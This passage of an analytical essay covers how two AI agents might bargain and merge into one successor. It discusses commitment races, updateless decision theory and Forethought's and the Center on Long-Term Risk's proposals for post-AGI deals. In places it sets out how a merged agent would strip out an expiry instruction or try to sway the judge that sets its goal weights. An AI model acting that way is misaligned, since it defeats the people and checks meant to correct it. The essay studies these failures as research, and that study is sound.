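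With diminishing returns, the waste can be much smaller. If each region instead has one unit of the square-root resource, and the weights are 3/7 and 4/7 in one region and the reverse in the other, each parent gets a total of 1.4. Matching weights would have given each of them 1.414.

The greatest danger to both parents may be failing to reach an agreement. Suppose A has also bound itself to strike first if talks fail. Each parent can either give way to the other's commitment or resist it. If both resist, each demands 64% of the resource, the talks collapse, and both strike. Suppose the war destroys all but 16% of the resource and each side has an even chance of winning what remains. The war is then worth 0.5 × √0.16 = 0.2 to each.

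| Utilities of A and B | B gives way | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.6 and 0.8 |
| A resists | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.2 and 0.2 |

This is another game of Chicken. Partial reflection could make matters worse, because a parent might learn that others can exploit it if it gives way, but not yet have considered what happens when both sides resist.

In Soto's account of how such a clash could happen, an agent starts to think about what its rival might do, then worries that it will learn something that makes it easier to manipulate. So it immediately commits to an aggressive policy based on vague first impressions, hoping its rival will notice and back down. If both agents do this, they get the conflict neither wanted. Soto mentions value handshakes among the kinds of coordination that superintelligences might fail to achieve for this reason.

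### Parents that are already updateless

An updateless A seems safe from the original bad bargain, because it follows the policy it would have chosen before learning of B's commitment. If that policy is to resist, and B can predict this, B gains nothing by committing. If the same policy later recommends merging on certain terms, A has no reason to regret them, because it still judges them from the standpoint from which it chose the policy.

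But that standpoint includes only what A knew and had thought of at the time. Macé and colleagues extend their game of Chicken by adding a "crazy" opponent that dares whatever Alice does. If Alice meets one with probability p, always daring is worth −10p, while swerving whenever her opponent dares is worth −1, so always daring is better only if p is below 1/10.

Suppose Alice became updateless before considering that such opponents might exist. She commits to daring, sees her opponent dare, and keeps going. If she would have put p at 1/2 after more thought, her policy is worth −5 by that estimate, compared with −1 for swerving. Macé and colleagues examine commitments that an agent can revise when it thinks of new possibilities, but an agent that keeps to its first plan lacks this protection.

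A could make the same mistake with B. Resisting B's commitment is better for A than giving way only if B has more than a 2/3 chance of foreseeing the resistance. If A put the chance at 0.9 when it became updateless, resisting was worth 0.74 to it, compared with 0.6 for giving way. If more thought would have lowered the estimate to 0.4, resisting was really worth only 0.44.

An updateless agent can still learn, because its policy can specify a different action for every discovery it can anticipate. As Soto explains, the difficulty is choosing which discoveries should affect its actions. If A responds to what it learns about B, it can avoid some wars that it would fight if it ignored the information, but B may be able to exploit the response. A has to decide whether to respond using its early beliefs, which may be the ones it most needs to correct.

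An updateless parent may therefore lose less by merging, but partly because it has already given up some of its freedom to revise. Until it merges, A still has its own resources and its original goal, so if its policy allows revision, it can use what it learns to get better terms for that goal. A complete merger takes this away, because any agent that later discovers a mistake in the bargain will judge it by the weights that the mistake produced.

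## Whether to merge early, wait, or write in room for revision

A parent that doubts its own decision theory could think longer before it merges. But its rival may use the delay to commit itself, and some bargains are possible only while neither side knows how things will turn out.

### Deals that need shared uncertainty

A homeowner has to buy insurance before lightning strikes the house, because afterwards no insurer will cover the damage. *The Two Faces of Information*, a 2021 working paper in economics, makes the general point that public news helps people protect themselves but also stops them from sharing risks whose outcomes it reveals. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this idea to agreements made before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

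In the main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take almost everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Under a deal, each would get 5,000. Suppose each power's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so every tenfold increase is worth the same. Winning is then worth 4 and losing 0, so the gamble is worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units, which is one-fiftieth of what each would get under the deal.

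A deal can benefit both sides even when one is more likely to win. If the US has a probability p of winning, the gamble is worth 4p to it, while 5,000 units are worth about 3.7. It therefore accepts an even split if p is below about 0.92, and China accepts one if p is above about 0.08. Outside that range, some deal would still benefit both, but the split would have to be uneven. At p = 0.99, the US would demand at least 91% of the resources.

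The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that utility is logarithmic. If utility were the square root of resources, the gamble would be as good as about 2,550 guaranteed units. If utility were proportional to resources, the gamble would be as good as 5,000, and the deal would gain nothing. Alexander's paperclip and thumbtack AIs, as described so far, have proportional utility, so they have reason to avoid a destructive war but no reason to insure each other against losing.

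Forethought measures the surplus from a deal by adding up the guaranteed amounts that each power would value as much as the gamble, then subtracting the total from 10,000. The surplus is 9,800 units at even odds and 879 at 99 to 1. A rational forecaster cannot expect its estimate of the odds to move in a particular direction, and a move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards them increases it. The expected surplus can therefore only shrink with time.

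That makes a short delay look worse than it is. There are 10,000 units to divide whenever the powers make the deal, and the surplus shrinks because the stronger side's fallback improves. Suppose they start at even odds and wait until one has pulled ahead, without knowing in advance which it will be. They then give each side its fallback plus half the surplus. The last column shows the guaranteed amount that each power would now consider as good as waiting.

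| Odds when they make the deal | Surplus | Units for the stronger and weaker side | Worth today to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 9,800 | 5,000 and 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 90–10 | 6,016 | 6,989 and 3,011 | 4,587 |
| 99–1 | 879 | 9,560 and 440 | 2,052 |
| Outcome certain | None | 10,000 and 1 | 100 |

Each power loses about 8% by waiting until the odds reach 90 to 10, and 98% by waiting until the outcome is certain. So they have some time to think, if they can tell how fast the odds are changing.

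A side that is already ahead may want to delay a deal. Suppose the US has an 80% chance of winning, which next year will become either 70% or 90%. If the surplus is split evenly, a deal now gives the US 5,789 units, and a deal next year gives it 6,148 on average. But China can offer the US 6,148 now. Each side then gets what it would have averaged by waiting, without the risk, so Forethought concludes that both should prefer to settle early.

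Philosophical uncertainty can also make a deal possible. In another of Forethought's examples, Ava and Ben each expect to own 50 units of resources. There is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is correct, and Ava thinks resources would do 100 times as much good if it is. Ben values them equally either way. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is correct, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it isn't. By their own measures, Ben's expected value rises from 50 to 50.4 and Ava's from 545 to about 1,040. If they waited for reflection to settle the question, one of them would have nothing to offer in return.

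None of this requires a merger. A and B could fix their shares while still unsure who is stronger, stay separate, and keep thinking. But whoever later turns out to be stronger will want to break the agreement. Forethought considers several ways to prevent this, such as growing at the same pace so that neither side can strike decisively, or building a joint enforcer. Another is to merge gradually, as European states did when they pooled trade policy and then, in many cases, their currencies.

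In a comment on finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a forum summary of the paper, OscarD goes further, proposing that the two powers build a single superintelligence. Another commenter, Will Aldred, identifies this as a values handshake. Building one superintelligence would solve the enforcement problem, but the powers would lose the chance to keep thinking separately.

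### The pressure to commit first

Delay is also dangerous because each side can gain by committing before the other. In a game of Chicken, for example, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose purely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such agents make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to threats they believe.

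Who wins the race to commit depends on what each agent knows, not on clock time. An agent loses if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own. Kokotajlo argues that the agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but that each does better individually by committing early.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, describes in its 2026 research agenda two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each needs some time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's. They could instead make commitments that lapse if the other side's demand turns out to be incompatible. But each might make its commitment unconditional for fear that a rival who knew it could lapse would demand more.

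Two AIs that both want to be fair can end up at war because they enforce different standards of fairness. In Kokotajlo's example, one binds itself to punish anyone who demands more than the Nash solution would give them, and the other does the same with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They would go to war over a difference of about four percentage points in how to split the resource.

Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a serious problem, and people seldom race to commit. But people also find it hard to bind themselves, while an AI might only have to change its code. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts changes to an agent's values or decision theory as commitments, so a merger counts as one. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, the center's researchers have begun testing whether current models will make commitments that unwisely rule out better bargains.

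### Merging now or waiting

In the bad bargain from the previous section, A gave way to B's commitment to strike first. If they merge today on those terms, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.8. Suppose A thinks that if it waits and reflects, it has a 30% chance of getting 0.8 instead. This figure has to cover both the chance that reflection changes A's mind and the chance that B then backs down. Otherwise A gets 0.6 as before. Waiting is then worth

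0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66

to A, as long as the talks survive. If they break down because both sides have committed to strike, the war is worth only 0.2 to each. With a probability r of a breakdown, waiting is worth

0.66 × (1 − r) + 0.2 × r

which is more than 0.6 if r is below 0.06/0.46, or about 13%.

B has no such reason to wait. Even if the talks were sure to survive, waiting would give B 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.74, less than the 0.8 it can have today, so B will press A to sign at once.

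If A can insist on waiting, though, it may not have to wait. A bargain today that gives A about 44% of the resource is worth 0.66 to A and 0.75 to B, and B would rather accept that than wait. A's doubts could therefore improve its terms even if it never resolves them.

B might be more willing to wait if it also thought reflection might show that it had been too timid. But if the parents agree about the probabilities, and today's bargain is on the Pareto frontier, they cannot both expect to gain by reopening its terms. Every division that reflection might lead to lies in the same convex region, so the average of those divisions does too, and no point in that region is better for both parents than today's bargain.

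Both agents could gain by agreeing on the delay before either knows whom a mistake would favour. But avoiding that gamble is worth only about 1% to each, so a risk above about 1.4% that the deal breaks down would cancel the gain.

A mistake that hurts both parents gives them a better reason to wait. Suppose reflection would also show them how to design a successor that gets 21% more out of the resource, perhaps because it can cooperate with agents that a causal successor would ignore. With square-root utilities, this raises each parent's utility by 10%. Waiting is now worth 0.726 to A and 0.814 to B if the talks don't break down. Both should wait if the risk of breakdown is below about 2%, which is B's limit. A would accept a risk of up to 24%.

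The parents could also make a breakdown in talks less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk has proposed that agents bargain as they otherwise would, but agree to honour the result of a simulated war if the talks fail. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair to do this. It is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were.

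For A and B, a simulated war with even odds and no destruction would be worth 0.5 to each instead of 0.2. A could then accept a breakdown risk of up to 37.5% while waiting. But less destructive conflict may also make the parents more likely to resist. In the earlier game where each parent either gives way or resists, A should resist only if B is at least 81% likely to give way when the alternative is a real war, but that threshold falls to 52% when the war is simulated.

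The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this danger. A party might join such a scheme only if the other side would make the same demands whether or not that party joined. To check this, each party would need to know how the other would have bargained in a situation that never arose.

### Safeguards that need someone to use them

Forethought accepts that early deals can be unwise. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became enormously rich. Children cannot sign long-term employment contracts for a similar reason. The paper suggests several safeguards, but they are designed for parties who still exist after signing, and the parties to a full merger do not.

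#### Expiry and renegotiation

A deal could cover only the next 20 years, with the parties negotiating what follows near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Forethought warns that whichever side is stronger at the new talks will dictate the terms, and that both sides may race to be stronger by then.

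In a full merger, A and B could program the merged agent to turn back into them in year 20, but the agent will remove that instruction unless turning back is part of its goal. If they instead give it a goal that ignores everything after year 20, it will have no reason to leave any resources for A and B.

They could also give the agent a bonus for releasing them. A bonus above 0.343 would outweigh even the loss from a war at the original odds, so it would guarantee their release. But the agent would then release them even if it knew they would fight.

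Parents who want an expiry date should therefore merge only some of their functions or resources and continue to exist alongside the joint agent. They can then stop at any stage before the last one.

#### A later judge

Courts can already cancel contracts signed under duress or by mistake. Forethought suggests that the parties could broaden these grounds by agreeing in advance to cancel their deal if a particular future AI model judges it badly conceived. The model would have to distinguish real mistakes, given what the parties could have known at the time, from regret at losing a fair gamble.

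If the judge is outside the merged agent, it needs enough power to enforce its verdict. Two parents that have pooled everything may have left nobody that strong. They could instead build obedience into the merged agent's goal, so that it maximises a weighted sum with whatever weights the judge announces. But this gives the agent a reason to influence the judge. If the weights are w on A and 1 − w on B, the highest score it can reach in the running example is

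√(w² + (1 − w)²)

The best possible score is 0.707 with equal weights, 0.714 with weights of 4/7 and 3/7, and 1 if one parent gets all the weight. The agent would therefore like the judge to give all the weight to one parent, and it wouldn't care which. The parents could rescale the weights so that the best possible score was 1 whatever the verdict. But once the agent had spent most of the resource, it would prefer a verdict that matched what it had already done.

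#### Caps

Forethought also suggests limiting what anyone can stake, perhaps to 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. Suppose A and B let a merged agent permanently divide a tenth of the resource, and leave the rest to bargain over later. If A gets only 36% of that tenth because of a mistake, but corrects the mistake in time to get 64% of the rest, A ends up with 61% of the whole. A's utility is then 0.78, compared with 0.6 if it had staked everything.

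A cap survives because A still exists and has something to bargain with. But the cap limits the merger's benefit as well as its damage. Because nine tenths of the resource is unsettled, both parents still have a reason to keep their armies.

Forethought also proposes testing whether each party understands the deal. This is easier to combine with a full merger because the test happens beforehand. However, somebody has to decide what counts as understanding. A test that everyone accepted could check whether A can calculate the odds of war, but not whether A has the right decision theory.

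### Writing revision into the goal

If nobody will be left to ask for better terms, the parents could make finding them one of the merged agent's goals. In a reply to finm, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt similarly suggests that the parties could agree on general principles and trust wiser successors to apply them fairly, rather than specify an exchange in advance.

Suppose the merged agent's goal is a weighted sum, using the weights A and B would have agreed to on the day of the merger if they had reflected enough. The agent doesn't know these weights yet. It thinks there is a 30% chance that A's weight should be 4/7 and a 70% chance that it should be 3/7. Because its score is proportional to the weights, it can use their average until it learns more. A's average weight is about 0.47, which gives A 44% of the resource.

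If the agent then discovers that the right weight is 4/7, it raises A's share to 64%. It accepts this correction, which a merged agent with fixed weights would refuse, because it has only learned what its goal recommends. It would give up as much as 1.7% of the resource to learn the right weight. Because the weights depend on what was true on the day of the merger, the agent can't change them by pressuring a judge.

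But B still prefers fixed weights that give it 0.8. If the agent finds the answer before spending anything, B expects 0.74 from this clause, the same as it would expect from waiting if there were no risk of war. The clause lets the parents avoid a breakdown in the talks, but B has to be willing to sign it.

A revision clause is also hard to word. Suppose the merged agent keeps the original weights unless A and B, after reflection, would both agree to change them. Reflection about decision theory doesn't change what B wants, so B would refuse any change that left it worse off, and the clause wouldn't help A. A and B therefore have to ask what bargain they would have struck with war as the alternative. But then they must say whether B's commitment to strike first counts as part of that alternative. A hoped reflection would answer that question, and if the clause settles it in advance, the merged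 agent cannot correct the answer.

Agreement on such a clause can also be spurious. OscarD suggests that the United States and China could agree on a process of moral reflection, design a curriculum of Western and Chinese texts, and let their joint superintelligence draw its own conclusions. Each side presumably expects the process to confirm its own political values, which OscarD counts as an advantage because it makes agreement easier. But the two sides would be agreeing for contradictory reasons, like Mongin's citizens who all wanted a bridge. They cannot both be right, so one side would get something it never meant to accept.

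### Open-minded updatelessness

There may be less need to hurry if A and B will honour bargains they never made. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post suggests that some agents could think for as long as they like, then carry out the deals they would have wanted while they were still uncertain. Whichever power gained 10,000 units would hand over 5,000, like an insurer paying people whose houses burned down even though they never bought a policy. The commenter admits that not all agents may be capable of this by the time it first matters. A would also have to be sure that B would honour the deal, since an ordinary causal agent that had already won would hand over nothing.

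An agent that keeps to its earlier plans also has to decide what to do when it thinks of a possibility those plans ignored, as a board-game player might discover halfway through that the game has another rule. Such a discovery differs from uncertainty about a possibility the agent had already considered. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan.

An open-minded agent, as Macé and colleagues define it, responds to a new possibility by imagining itself back at the start with that possibility in mind. It works out what probability it should have given the possibility and which policy would then have been best, considering only policies that fit what it has already done. It follows that policy from now on.

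In the earlier game of Chicken, Alice kept daring because she had settled her policy before she thought of "crazy" opponents, who dare no matter what she does. An open-minded Alice thinks of them when she sees her opponent dare, and swerves if she decides she should have considered them likely enough.

A normal opponent, which responds to its prediction of her, can foresee this and dare on purpose to make her think of crazy opponents. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0 because the same opponent would have swerved. Macé and colleagues therefore define another version that returns to the old plan whenever revising it would let someone exploit the agent in this way. This version of Alice dares, so a normal opponent swerves, but she crashes into every crazy one.

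The example proves that no rule can always choose the policy that was best from the starting point and avoid this kind of exploitation. Once Alice thinks crazy opponents are likely enough, her best policy is to swerve, but the only unexploitable policy is to dare. Macé and colleagues prefer the rule that can sometimes be exploited, because they think the other rule gives up too much to avoid exploitation.

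A merged agent could treat its weights in the same way, as the terms its parents should have agreed to given every possibility it has thought of since. B can't exploit this after a complete merger, because it no longer exists, but it could prepare beforehand. It made sense for A to resist B's commitment only if B was likely to foresee the resistance. B could therefore act recklessly before signing, so that the merged agent later takes seriously the possibility that B would have committed without trying to predict A's response. The agent may then conclude that A was right to give way, and leave B's 64% unchanged. The parents would need to specify which evidence from before the merger counts.

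Macé and colleagues also ask when an open-minded agent would want to close its mind. It might do so to save computation, because it fears that further thought would give it beliefs or preferences it now rejects, or because others respond differently to an agent that cannot change its plans. A merger relies on the last reason, since B disarms only if it can predict what the merged agent will do. The more the merged agent may revise, the harder its actions are to predict, and B may keep some weapons in case a revision goes against it.

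### Who decides what counts as wise

Open-minded updatelessness, as first defined, allows changes in response to new possibilities and better principles for assigning probabilities to them. It doesn't cover faults that A might find in its decision theory or in its idea of what makes a belief rational. A broader variant, "really open-minded" updatelessness, allows any change that a maximally wise version of the agent would endorse. This is closer to what A needs, but someone has to define "maximally wise" before the merger.

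Suppose A defines "wise" as having thought through all the consequences of its present principles for assigning probabilities. Centuries later, the merged agent concludes that beliefs should not take the form of exact probabilities at all. The definition doesn't allow for this, and the agent's goal refers to what A meant by "wise" on the day of the merger, so the agent must go on setting the weights by a method it now considers mistaken.

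A looser definition, such as "whatever A would come to accept after a very long time", avoids that problem but allows almost anything. A might come to accept a view because it was shown good arguments, or because B chose which arguments it saw first. To rule out manipulation, the parents would have to define it, and that definition would bind the merged agent too.

They could keep refining the wording before they merge, but this would delay the merger further. B would still have to agree to each improvement, and if the present terms favour B, it has little reason to help A find a better definition.
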